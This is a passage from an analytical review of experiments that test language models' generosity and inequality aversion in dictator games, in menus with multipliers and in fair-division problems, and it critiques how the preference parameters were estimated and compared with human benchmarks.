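| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16 | 44 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the prompt cast the model as Player A, eight of the ten models offered between 44% and 54% of the sum, while Gemma 3 and Maverick offered almost nothing. When the prompt addressed the model directly, which is closest to how a human participant would encounter the game, only four averaged near half. The paper's summary that most models favour equal splits is therefore true for the Player A prompt but doubtful for the direct one.

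Several models alternated between offers near zero and offers near half, so few of Maverick's offers may have been close to its 20% average.

The advice prompt states what Player A wants, and the correct advice is to offer nothing. Gemma 3, both Llama models and both Mistral Small models gave that advice or came close. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended giving away slightly more than half. Either they did not work out the payoffs or something else overrode the stated goal. Either explanation makes it hard to interpret their equal splits as a considered trade-off between their own payoff and someone else's. Scout's offer is better evidence of sharing, because Scout could evidently find the selfish answer, which it gave as an adviser, but still offered nearly half as a player.

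### From offers to parameters

Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model to the replies. They set the pot to 1, so a dictator who offers a share p keeps 1 − p. If the other player accepts, the dictator's utility is

U(p) = (1 − p) − β · max(1 − 2p, 0) − α · max(2p − 1, 0)

A dictator who offers a share p below half ends up ahead by 1 − 2p, and one who offers more than half ends up behind by 2p − 1. This report uses the standard notation, in which α is the weight on being behind and β is the weight on being ahead, although the paper swaps the two letters.

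Because the formula alone predicts only offers of zero or half, Cook and colleagues added a random term to the utility of every possible offer. The term comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and a parameter λ sets its size. The model is then assumed to pick whichever offer has the highest utility once the noise is included. With this kind of noise, the probability of an offer p is

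P(p) = exp(U(p)/λ) / Σ exp(U(q)/λ)

where q runs over the possible offers of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. When λ is close to zero, the best offer nearly always wins. When λ is very large, all eleven offers are about equally likely. The last step is maximum likelihood, which looks for the α, β and λ that make the observed replies most probable.

The paper reports its estimates as natural logarithms, so its 0.596 for Mistral v0.3 means a β of e^0.596, or 1.81. The next table converts all of the estimates, and the paragraphs after it explain the recalculation in its last column.

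| Model | β (ahead) | α (behind) | λ (noise) | β that fits equally well if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
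| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

With Mistral v0.3's estimates, the formula gives a 45% chance of an equal split, a 21% chance of an offer of 40%, a 13% chance of an offer of 60%, and less than a 1% chance of an offer of nothing.

Gemma 3 is missing because it offered zero every time. When a model's offers never vary, the likelihood keeps rising as λ shrinks, so there is no best estimate. For the same reason, the method could not produce an estimate for a model that always offered exactly half.

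The estimates also do not describe a model's behavior under every prompt. For Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, they imply average offers of about 43% and 49%, which is close to what the two models offered as Player A but far above the 16% and 29% they offered when the prompt addressed them directly.

### Three parameters from two numbers

Without noise, a dictator with a β of 0.6 and one with a β of 3.7 would both give half in this game. Their replies differ only through the noise term, because a higher β makes an offer of 40% a worse mistake and therefore a rarer one. Any estimate above 0.5 thus depends on how tightly the replies cluster around half and on how much noise there is.

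The game does not reveal how much noise there is either. If d is the distance between an offer and an equal split, the utility formula simplifies to

- U = 1/2 − (2β − 1) · d for offers below half
- U = 1/2 − (2α + 1) · d for offers above half

The probability formula divides U by λ, so α, β and λ affect the predicted replies only through two ratios, (2β − 1)/λ and (2α + 1)/λ. The first sets how quickly offers become less likely as they fall below half, and the second does the same for offers above half. These ratios cannot determine all three parameters, because multiplying λ, 2β − 1 and 2α + 1 by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged.

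For Mistral v0.3, a β of 1.81 with an α of 1.66 and a λ of 0.34 fits exactly as well as a β of 0.80 with an α of 0 and a λ of 0.08. The first set describes a dictator who is strongly averse to inequality and chooses erratically, while the second describes one who is less averse and chooses more consistently. More replies to the same prompt would not help decide between the two sets.

A program that searches for the maximum will still stop at some point, which depends on where the search began or on some further restriction. The paper describes neither. Its standard errors are small for most models, but they come from repeating the fit on resampled replies, so they may show only that the program keeps stopping near the same point.

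The last column of the table gives the β that produces the same probabilities when α is 0, the lowest value the Fehr–Schmidt model allows. Seven of the eight estimates above 1 fall to between 0.70 and 0.90. OLMo 2 stays above 1 because it offered more than half fairly often. Under this formula, an offer above half can only be noise, so the estimated noise is high, and it then takes a high β to explain why so few offers fell below half. OLMo 2's high β is therefore poor evidence that it has an exceptional dislike of being ahead.

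The α estimates, which are meant to measure envy, are even less informative. A dictator who gives half or less never ends up with less than the recipient, so α depends entirely on how rarely a model offers more than half. Selfish dictators never offer more than half either, so a high α could reflect selfishness rather than envy. Maverick has the lowest β of the nine models and the highest α, which would make it the most envious model in the study, but that estimate only reflects how seldom it offered more than half.

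Cook and colleagues argue that the Fehr–Schmidt model explains the replies well, partly because the noise parameter λ is small. But λ is measured as a share of the pot, so values between 0.25 and 0.38 imply noise with a standard deviation of about a third to a half of the pot. λ could also be several times lower without worsening the fit, so the estimate doesn't show whether the noise is small or large.

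The sign of 2β − 1 does not depend on λ, so the finding that β is above 0.5 for eight models and below 0.5 for Maverick still holds. It restates in formal terms that eight models' offers clustered around half and Maverick's were closer to zero.

### Are the models more averse to inequality than people?

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they could fit except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people are in similar experiments. Their human benchmark, given in logs, is −0.86 for the weight on being ahead and −0.71 for the weight on being behind, or 0.42 and 0.49 unlogged. They credit these values to Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), which pooled 85 estimates from 26 articles.

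The benchmark figures do not match Nunnari and Pozzi's averages, which are 0.426 for being behind and 0.290 for being ahead. The benchmark of 0.42 for being ahead is very close to the human average for being behind, perhaps because the two papers use the letters in opposite ways, but 0.49 matches neither average. A later version with 40 articles, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, gives averages of 0.467 for being behind and 0.331 for being ahead.

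Correcting the benchmark makes the models look even more extreme, with a β of 1.5 to 3.7 against a human average of about 0.3. This is a reason to doubt the estimates. A player with a β above 1 would throw away their own money to reduce their lead over someone else, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible. The highest of the 144 human estimates of β in the later meta-analysis is 0.97. It would be remarkable if eight language models were willing to throw money away, and Cook and colleagues' game did not let them. A dictator in a fixed-sum game can close a gap only by giving money to the other player, and a β of 0.51 is enough to justify that.

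Comparing one model with a human average is also misleading. Fehr and Schmidt originally assumed that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6. The average β in that population is 0.315, almost the same as in the meta-analyses, yet 40% of its members would split a fixed sum equally. A model that gives half behaves like those 40%, and its offers do not show that its β is higher than theirs.

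The human estimates also come mostly from different tasks. More than half of the tasks that Nunnari and Pozzi list for β in the later version are menus in which equality conflicts with a larger total, and only 6% are standard dictator games. Those menus can distinguish a β of 0.6 from one of 0.9. The type of task also seems to affect the estimate, because β averaged 0.31 in tasks where one person decides alone and 0.11 in games where the other players' actions also matter.

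Comparing the offers themselves avoids most of these problems. As Player A, eight of the models Cook and colleagues tested gave 44% or more, compared with Engel's human average of about 28%. When the prompt addressed the models directly, six gave clearly more than 28%, one gave about the same, and three gave less. Many of these models were therefore more generous than the average human dictator. It remains unknown how averse to inequality they were beyond the minimum that an equal split requires.

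### GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen

Researchers have used the dictator game on language models since GPT-3.5. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a review of published experiments, includes two early examples. Brookins and DeBacker had GPT-3.5-Turbo play the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma, and told it to answer as an undergraduate so they could compare it with student participants. Mei and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and two web versions of ChatGPT in six games, including the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games.

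Wang and colleagues repeated four of Mei and colleagues' games with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 100 valid replies per model for each decision and compared them with the human data from the earlier study. Their dictator game is the standard one, with $100 to divide, so its rules give no reason to confuse it with an ultimatum game. However, the prompt includes an example in which the dictator keeps $60 and gives $40.

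GPT-4o gave $50 in all 100 replies. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen each gave significantly more than the human participants, while Llama did not differ significantly from them. So Cook and colleagues' unusual rule doesn't fully explain the tendency to give more than people do. Newer models have since replaced all four, and neither study shows how the current ones would divide the money.

Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of Turing test on the replies. They repeatedly drew one answer from a model and one from the human data, and checked which was more common among the human answers. GPT-4o passed in every game, which they take as a sign that more advanced models can behave like humans. But a model that always gave the most common human answer could never lose, even though a hundred people would give a wide range of answers. That lack of variety matters a great deal when a model is used to predict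 what a group of people will do.

GPT-4o's answers as the responder in an ultimatum game make its equal splits harder to explain by inequity aversion. In all 100 replies, it would accept as little as $1 out of $100. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, that requires an α (aversion to being behind) of about 0.01 or less, whereas giving away half requires a β (aversion to being ahead) of at least 0.5. These values contradict Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. Human estimates often contradict it too, with β at least as large as α in 83 of the 140 pairs in Nunnari and Pozzi's later data. Still, GPT-4o's choices are more like those of someone who is careful not to take too much than those of someone who objects to unequal payoffs in general.

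### What could produce an equal split?

Inequity aversion with any β above 0.5 leads to an equal split of a fixed sum, and so does any impartial, strictly concave welfare function. Even some bias toward oneself is hard to detect when ε is high. A dictator with an ε of 10 who gives their own payoff one and a half times the weight of the other person's would keep about 51%, which rounds to an even split if answers come in steps of 10%.

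Equal splits could also have other explanations. A model may have learned the norm that two people with equal claims split money evenly, and may apply it without comparing payoffs. Cook and colleagues found that offers generally fell when they disguised the game as a business transaction such as a currency trade, which fits a norm about sharing better than a fixed dislike of unequal payoffs. A model may also mistake the game for an ultimatum game and offer what it expects the other player to accept, as Phi 4's stated reason suggests.

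The least interesting possibility is that some models tend to answer "half" when a question asks for a proportion. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 are the most likely cases, since they recommended about half even when the prompt told them to get Player A as much as possible. DeepSeek gave similar-looking answers in two of Wang and colleagues' other games. In one, it could open up to 100 boxes, earning a dollar for each, or nothing if any box it opened contained a bomb. It consistently opened 50, which isn't evidence of a habit because opening 50 also maximises expected winnings.

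The public goods game is more informative. Each of four players has $20, and every dollar contributed pays 50 cents to each player, including the contributor. Contributing a dollar therefore costs the contributor 50 cents and raises the total by a dollar. A selfish player contributes nothing, and a player who cares only about the total contributes all $20. DeepSeek consistently contributed $10, which neither motive explains. It may have a habit of choosing the midpoint, but an inequity-averse player might also contribute $10 if they expected the others to contribute about that much.

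The explanation probably differs from model to model. Scout offers close to nothing as an adviser and about half as a player, which suggests a norm or a concern for the other player, while OLMo 2's offers look more like a habit. These explanations all predict the same or nearly the same answer when the sum is fixed, but their predictions diverge when a dollar given away is worth more or less than a dollar to the recipient.

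## What do models give when giving changes the total?

Suppose every dollar a dictator gives away becomes m dollars for the recipient. A dictator who starts with E and gives g keeps E − g, the recipient gets m · g, and the total is E + (m − 1) · g. The total grows with the gift when m is above 1 and shrinks when m is below 1, so a researcher who varies m can separate motives that all lead to the same 5–5 split of a fixed $10.

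### What each motive predicts

A dictator who wants equal payoffs gives g = E/(1 + m), the gift at which E − g = m · g. A dictator who cares only about the total gives everything when m is above 1, gives nothing when m is below 1, and is indifferent among gifts when m is exactly 1. A dictator who habitually answers "half" gives E/2 whatever the multiplier.

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a dictator who is still ahead has the utility

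U = (E − g) − β · [(E − g) − m · g]

Each dollar given costs the dictator a dollar and shrinks their lead over the recipient by 1 + m dollars, so giving is worthwhile only if β is greater than 1/(1 + m). Once payoffs are equal, giving another dollar would cost the dictator money and put them behind, so they stop. The model therefore predicts a gift of either E/(1 + m) or nothing.

An isoelastic welfare function with equal weights, where ε measures the priority for the worse off, usually predicts something in between. At the best gift, the last dollar adds as much to W on the recipient's side as it takes away on the dictator's:

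(E − g)^(−ε) = m · (m · g)^(−ε)

Rearranging gives the ratio of the amount given to the amount kept:

g / (E − g) = m^((1 − ε)/ε)

With $10 and m = 3, the exponent is 1 at ε = 0.5, so the dictator gives three times as much as they keep, or $7.50. At ε = 1, the exponent is 0 and the gift is $5. At ε = 2, the ratio of the gift to the amount kept is 1/√3 and the gift is $3.66. As ε grows, the exponent approaches −1 and the gift approaches $2.50, the amount that makes the payoffs equal.

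| Motive | Gift at m = 1/3 | Gift at m = 1 | Gift at m = 3 | Total at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total only | 0 | Any | 10 | 30 |
| Isoelastic, ε = 0.5 | 2.50 | 5 | 7.50 | 25 |
| Isoelastic, ε = 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Habit of halving | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Isoelastic, ε = 2 | 6.34 | 5 | 3.66 | 17.32 |
| Equal payoffs, or very large ε | 7.50 | 5 | 2.50 | 15 |
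| Fehr–Schmidt, β = 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 2.50 | 15 |

When m is 3, the dictators who care most about equality give less than those who care mostly about the total. A gift of $2.50 leaves both people with $7.50, while a gift of $5 leaves the recipient with three times as much as the dictator. The order reverses when m is 1/3. A strict egalitarian then gives $7.50, which leaves both people with $2.50 and halves the total. The size of a single gift is therefore hard to interpret, and the useful evidence is how the gift changes with m. It rises with m if ε is below 1 and falls if ε is above 1.

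This comparison also works for a dictator who favours themselves. If the dictator's own payoff counts *a* times as much as the recipient's, the ratio of giving to keeping is divided by *a*^(1/ε) at every multiplier. That factor cancels when comparing two multipliers, so researchers can estimate ε without knowing *a*, which they cannot do from a single fixed-sum game.

### Using the multiplier to measure β

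Cook and colleagues' estimates of β for eight models, which ran from about 1.5 to 3.7, imply extreme giving at low multipliers. A dictator with a β above 1 equalises payoffs at any multiplier. At m = 0.1, they would give away $9.09 of their $10, leaving both people with 91 cents. At m = 0, where a gift destroys the money, they would destroy all of it. A dictator with a β of 0.8, which fits most of the same replies about as well, gives nothing once m falls below 0.25. A few games with low multipliers would show which description is right, and a β of 0.8 seems much more likely.

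The same test would help interpret the results of *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which estimated a β of about 0.54 and an α of about 0.45 for Google's Gemma from the ultimatum game. The paper describes Gemma as more like a utilitarian agent, because it accepts almost every positive offer, and also as more averse to inequality than people are. These descriptions predict different gifts when the multiplier is 3. A utilitarian would give all $10, while a Fehr–Schmidt dictator with a β of 0.54 would give $2.50, and would give nothing if the multiplier were below about 0.85.

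### How people respond to the price of giving

The standard human comparison is a 2002 experiment by the economists James Andreoni and John Miller. In it, 176 students divided tokens that were worth more to one player than to the other, usually by a factor of up to three. About 23% of the students kept everything in every decision, 14% always equalised payoffs and 6% always maximised the total. When Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these three rules, the groups grew to about 47%, 30% and 22%.

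These figures are a reason not to compare a model with the "average person". As m rises, someone who always maximises the total gives more and someone who always equalises payoffs gives less, so their average describes neither of them. On average, Andreoni and Miller's participants gave away a somewhat larger share when giving was worth more to the recipient. Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population would give away a smaller share over part of this range. With $10 and m = 1, the 40% with a β of 0.6 give $5 and everyone else gives nothing, for an average of $2. At m = 4, the 30% with a β of 0.25 also give, but each giver gives only $2, so the average falls to $1.40.

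### ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4o

Brookins and DeBacker found that ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give away half of its endowment, and interpreted this as fairness. In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafaï (2025) repeated the experiment and added a factor that multiplied the donation. This let them compare three explanations: inequality aversion, altruism, and a focal point, meaning an answer that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

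One study concluded that ChatGPT-3.5's donations reflected a focal point, 50%. An inequality-averse dictator who gives half of a fixed sum should give less than half when the gift is multiplied by more than 1 before it reaches the recipient. An altruist should usually give more as the multiplier rises, and a dictator drawn to 50% should give half whatever the multiplier is. If the study's conclusion is right, ChatGPT-3.5's equal splits show almost nothing about how it weighs one person's payoff against another's.

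Dodivers and Rafaï found that altruism explained ChatGPT-4o's decisions better than inequality aversion did, but altruism can take several forms. The simplest altruist adds up the two payoffs, counting each of the recipient's dollars as w dollars of their own. They give everything when m is above 1/w and nothing when it is below. With w = 1, they are indifferent among all ways of dividing a fixed sum, so a convention of equal sharing could easily determine how much they give. Someone with an ε between 0 and 1 would raise their gift gradually as m rises.

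Either version could explain why GPT-4o split the money equally in Wang and colleagues' dictator game but accepted $1 in their ultimatum game. Rejecting that offer would have cost the two players a combined $100.

### Halving, or an ε of 1?

The derivation shows a gap in the argument about ChatGPT-3.5, because giving the same fraction at every multiplier is consistent with an ordinary welfare function as well as with a habit. An impartial chooser with ε = 1, who maximises the product of the two payoffs, also gives half at every multiplier. A chooser with ε = 1 who favours themselves gives a smaller constant fraction, such as 30% or 40%.

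A researcher could distinguish maximising the product of the players' final amounts from habitually halving the $10 by giving one player extra money before the game starts. Suppose the dictator has $10 to divide and m = 3. If the recipient already has $15, a dictator who maximises the product chooses g to make (10 − g) · (15 + 3g) as large as possible, which gives g = $2.50. If the dictator instead has an extra $5 set aside and the recipient starts with nothing, the product is largest when g = $7.50. A habit of halving the $10 leads to a gift of $5 in both cases, as does a norm of dividing the $10 equally regardless of what the players already own.

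Another method is to offer a choice between two complete allocations, so a model can't answer "half". A chooser with ε = 1 prefers (750, 375) to (400, 400). This test has the opposite weakness, since a model that simply picks matching numbers will choose (400, 400) and appear strongly averse to inequality. Using both methods on the same model would be best.

To separate a numerical habit from a norm about sharing, researchers need questions that have a similar range of answers but involve no other person. The best answer should be far from the middle, such as 20 or 80, unlike in Wang and colleagues' box-opening task.

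### What changes inside Llama

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of giving inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's smaller models. In the ordinary game with $100, the model gave 46.4% on average. Calling it a "generous decision maker" in the prompt raised this only to 49.1%, while calling it "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%. The researchers calculated each average from the probabilities the model assigned to its ten most likely next tokens, which avoids random variation from sampling replies.

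They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that are easier to interpret. They compared the activity under the generous and selfish prompts to find features associated with the difference, and combined the most relevant ones into a "steering vector". Adding this vector to the model's activity made the model give more when the prompt assigned no character, and subtracting it made the model give less.

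Adding the vector also raised the amount given when Zhang and colleagues set the multiplier to 0.25 or 4, and they report similar results for 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10. The vector seems to affect willingness to give money, regardless of how giving changes the total or the gap between payoffs. Increased concern for the total or for equality would not easily explain these results. At m = 0.25, a stronger concern for the total should reduce giving, because each dollar given lowers the total by 75 cents. At m = 4, a gift of $20 equalises the payoffs, so giving more than that widens a gap in the recipient's favour.

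The prompt's wording may contribute to this. The instruction is still to "divide $100", and the multiplier appears only in the other player's payoff, written as $0.25x or $4x. A model could easily miss that the payoffs no longer add up to 100. It would be reasonable to check that the model can calculate both payoffs before interpreting its gift as a trade-off.

The feature labels also do not settle the question about halving. Zhang and colleagues classified a feature as "Fairness" if any of the ten words or numbers it promoted most appeared on a list that includes "fair" and "equity", but also "half", "middle" and "50". One of their examples mainly promotes "intermediate" and "middle". Such a feature might represent a norm of fairness or just a tendency to choose the middle of a range. As a placebo test, they applied the steering vector to three short arithmetic puzzles and found negligible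 changes, so the vector probably does not disturb numerical answers in general. However, each puzzle has one correct answer, so the test is weak evidence about what the vector does when any number from 0 to 100 is allowed.

### Six menus and four models

When models choose between complete allocations, the prompt doesn't have to explain a multiplier. Horton and colleagues gave six of Charness and Rabin's dictator menus to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model. Each model answered every menu 100 times without a persona and 100 times under each of three instructed personas. Each pair in the table lists A's payoff first, then that of B, the dictator. The last column shows how many of Charness and Rabin's participants chose the left option.

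| Left | Right | Larger total | Smaller gap | Larger payoff for B | People choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) | (750, 375) | Right | Left | Left | 52% |
| (300, 600) | (700, 500) | Right | Right | Left | 67% |
| (200, 700) | (600, 600) | Right | Right | Left | 27% |
| (0, 800) | (400, 400) | Tie | Right | Left | 78% |
| (400, 400) | (750, 400) | Right | Left | Tie | 31% |
| (800, 200) | (0, 0) | Left | Right | Left | 100% |

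In both the second and third menus, B can give up 100 to raise A's payoff by 400, a multiplier of 4. Only 33% of people did so when it would put them behind A, compared with 73% when it would make the payoffs equal. Someone who cared only about the total would give in both cases, so the difference shows that people also care about their relative position, even though few destroy money to improve it.

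Without a persona, the four models answered quite differently from the human participants. Horton and colleagues describe GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek as efficiency-minded and Llama as seemingly more selfish. Each model's answers were fairly consistent with one another. The GPT-4o result fits what Dodivers and Rafaï found with a different kind of task, so either finding is less likely to be an artifact of one prompt.

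The result for Llama is less certain. The left option is best for B in five of the six menus and ties in the other, so a model that always picked the left option would look perfectly selfish. A model that maximises the total has to choose the right option in most menus but the left one when the alternative is (0, 0), and a preference for one position can't produce that pattern. Reversing the order of the options would show whether Llama chooses by its own payoff or by position.

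The instructed personas greatly changed the models' choices. Each of three prompts told the model that it cared only about fairness between the players, only about the total payoff, or only about its own payoff. With few exceptions, the models chose accordingly, picking the smallest gap, the largest total or the largest payoff for themselves. The main exception was that DeepSeek and Llama, when instructed to care only about fairness, did not choose (0, 0) over (800, 200), although (0, 0) would have given both players the same amount. "Fairness" evidently need not mean closing a gap when that leaves both players worse off, and a human participant might well have read the instruction the same way.

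These results show that the models can apply each rule when a prompt asks for it, so their choices without a persona probably don't come from an inability to find the equal or the selfish option. A persona in the prompt is also enough to replace one pattern with another, so the label "efficiency-minded" supports only limited conclusions about a model.

The menus are also less informative about the welfare function than this label suggests. When GPT-4o had the persona that cared only about the total, it chose left in the menu with (0, 0) and right in the other five. An isoelastic function with any ε above 0 and below about 11.7 leads to the same six choices. In the second and third menus, the option with the larger total is also more equal and better for the worse-off person. The first menu is the only one where the option with the larger total gives the worse-off person less, and the difference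 is just 25.

GPT-4o's choices under that persona show one small sign of preferring equality. The options (0, 800) and (400, 400) have the same total, yet it chose the equal one every time. It may use equality to break ties, or it may choose the right-hand option when the instruction favours neither. A rule that maximises the total and breaks ties in favour of equality would also produce its even splits of a fixed sum.

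Horton and colleagues then looked for the mixture of the three personas that best reproduced the human choices. For GPT-4o, it was 53% self-interested, 37% efficient and 10% inequity-averse. For the other three models, the inequity-averse persona had no weight and the self-interested one had between 51% and 56%. The researchers also tested the mixtures on Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, where player A first decides whether to let player B choose. The average squared error was 0.094, about half the 0.182 for models without personas. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses the same six menus to train its simulated participants.

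People may still dislike inequality even though the inequity-averse persona is missing from the fit. That persona cares only about fairness, while most people who value equality also want money. A mixture of pure types can miss someone who will give up 25 to avoid a gap but not 200. The fit is better evidence that a few simple rules can approximate a group's choices than that each person in the group follows one of them.

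### A larger set of menus

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, gave many more menus to eight models, two from the GPT family, four of Meta's LLaMA models and two from Mistral. The model played B and chose between two allocations, in which each player could receive 0, 200, 400 or 600 points. The prompts asked it to reason step by step before choosing. Leng and Yuan call their method SUVA, for "State-Understanding-Value-Action", because it tracks how the values mentioned in the reasoning relate to the final choice.

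Most of the models did not simply maximise their own payoff, and their choices often reflected what Leng and Yuan call social welfare considerations. More capable models were less self-interested than weaker ones in the GPT and Mistral families, but more self-interested in the LLaMA family. The LLaMA result agrees loosely with Horton and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 70B looked selfish, and with the nearly equal split that Zhang and colleagues got from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, though the tasks are too different for a proper comparison.

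The models were also more likely to help the other player when their reasoning mentioned altruism, fairness or cooperation, and less likely when it mentioned self-interest or competition. This correlation does not establish that a model first adopted a value and then acted on it, because the same tendency could produce both the reasoning and the choice.

The set of payoffs is much better for measuring selfishness than for measuring the trade-off between equality and the total. There are 120 possible menus, ignoring the order of the options. In 42 of them, the allocation with the larger total also has the larger gap between the players. In 32 of these 42, choosing the more equal allocation violates the Pareto principle because it is worse for one player and better for neither, as in (200, 200) against (200, 600).

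In the remaining ten menus, the more equal allocation gives someone a higher payoff. Most of these are still easy for an impartial chooser, who doesn't mind which player gets which amount. For example, such a chooser would treat (600, 200) as equivalent to (200, 600), which is better than (200, 400) because one player gets more and the other gets the same. The only hard choice is between (200, 200) and an allocation of 600 to one player and nothing to the other, which appears twice because either player can get the 600. An isoelastic function gives the equal pair a higher value when ε is above about 0.37.

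So all 120 menus together can show only whether an impartial chooser's ε is above or below that one value. They can't distinguish a mild priority for the worse off from maximin, except where maximin produces a tie. A model that often gives up its own points for the other player may therefore be giving weight to the total, the worse-off player's payoff or both.

### Evidence from models of 2026

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues published in 2026 but tested a model from 2024. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested three newer models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. These are mid-sized models that the researchers could run on their own machines, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

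Abels and colleagues used 15 sets of choices, including budgets in the style of Andreoni and Miller's, where the value of a gift varies. They fitted all of the answers with one formula. Leaving out a term for environmental benefits, which some of the tasks included, it is

U = θₘ · [(1 − θₐ) · own payoff + θₐ · other's payoff] − θₑ · |difference between the payoffs|

A θₐ of 0.5 means that a dollar counts the same whoever receives it, and a positive θₑ means a dislike of unequal payoffs, whoever gets more. When the prompt didn't say what to value, all three models had a θₐ of roughly 0.5 and a θₑ close to zero. A dictator with those values should give everything when m is above 1 and nothing when m is below 1. Horton and colleagues saw the same broad preference for a larger total in GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek.

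A θₐ of 0.5 with no weight on the gap means that the models give the other player's payoff the same weight whether that player is ahead or behind. Charness and Rabin's human participants, by contrast, gave on average no weight to the payoff of someone ahead of them.

But the formula is linear and has no counterpart to ε. A model that gave half at every multiplier, or increased its gift gradually, would fit neither the pure total nor the penalty for a gap. The fitting procedure might then attribute much of its behaviour to the separate parameters for random error. The near-zero θₑ is good evidence against a strong, constant dislike of gaps, but weaker evidence against a concave welfare function.

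The preference for a larger total largely disappeared when the same models played games, which is a bigger problem for predicting their behaviour. This public goods game had two players instead of the four in Wang and colleagues' version, but contributing again cost the contributor money and raised the total. For instance, if the contributor recovers 0.5 of each unit contributed and the partner gains 0.8, the contributor gives up 0.5 to provide 0.8, a multiplier of 1.6. A player who values both payoffs equally should contribute everything, at least if the environmental effect doesn't count against contributing.

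Muse and Qwen, and to a lesser extent Gemma, instead kept high payoffs for themselves and left their partners with low ones. The estimated θₐ was close to zero in all three games that Abels and colleagues studied. The difference remained in the final round, when no future cooperation was at stake, so long-term strategy alone cannot explain it.

Several features of the games could be responsible. The prompts told the model which fixed rule its partner would follow, such as copying the model's previous move, and such a partner may seem more like a program than a person with interests. Contributions also helped or harmed the environment, depending on the scenario. Or the models may treat a question about dividing money as a request to be fair and a game as a request to win. Testing the same three models on a plain dictator game with several multipliers, using both kinds of wording, would help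 separate these explanations because that game has no scripted partner or environmental effect.

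## How do models divide resources among other people?

When a model plays for itself, its choices depend partly on how much weight it gives its own payoff, and that weight can change with the setting, as it did for the three models Abels and colleagues studied. Third-party allocation removes this problem because the model gets nothing under any option. A choice between two complete allocations then directly bounds ε, the priority the model gives to the worse off.

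The drawback is that the model's goal then comes only from the prompt. Most of the experiments below ask for a *fair* allocation, and a model might answer differently if asked for the *best* one.

### Envy-free, equitable, proportional

Families who divide an inheritance often have to share things that they cannot split and that they value differently. Economists and computer scientists call this problem fair division and have several criteria for a good solution. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with two people and three goods, which are called a lamp, a clock and a radio here. Person 1 values them at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25, so each person's values add up to 100.

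An allocation is envy-free if nobody values someone else's bundle more than their own. It is equitable if everyone values their own bundle equally or, where that is impossible, if the gap between the best-off and worst-off person is as small as possible. It is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of what they think all the goods are worth, which is 50 here.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Payoffs | Total | Criterion met |
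|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Clock | (45, 40) | 85 | Envy-free |
| Radio | Lamp | (35, 35) | 70 | Equitable |
| Lamp | Clock, radio | (45, 65) | 110 | Maximin |
| Lamp, radio | Clock | (80, 40) | 120 | Largest total |

In the top row neither person wants to swap, but nobody gets the radio. In the equitable row both people have 35, but person 1 envies person 2 because person 1 would rather have the lamp. No proportional allocation exists. Person 1 needs two goods to reach 50, which leaves person 2 with at most 40. Giving two goods to person 2 instead leaves person 1 with at most 45.

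The equitable allocation throws away the clock. Choosing it violates the Pareto principle because both people would be better off with (45, 40) or (45, 65). Equitability, unlike envy-freeness, also requires comparing one person's points with another's, which makes sense only if a point means the same to both.

### What four models proposed

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems of this kind from a 2007 questionnaire by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, who had collected people's answers. Each problem involves a few people and three to six goods, and three of the problems also include a small sum of money. Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest allocation 100 times per problem. The models could leave goods unallocated. The table gives the percentage of answers that met each criterion, and one answer can meet several.

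| | Smallest gap | Envy-free | Maximin | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

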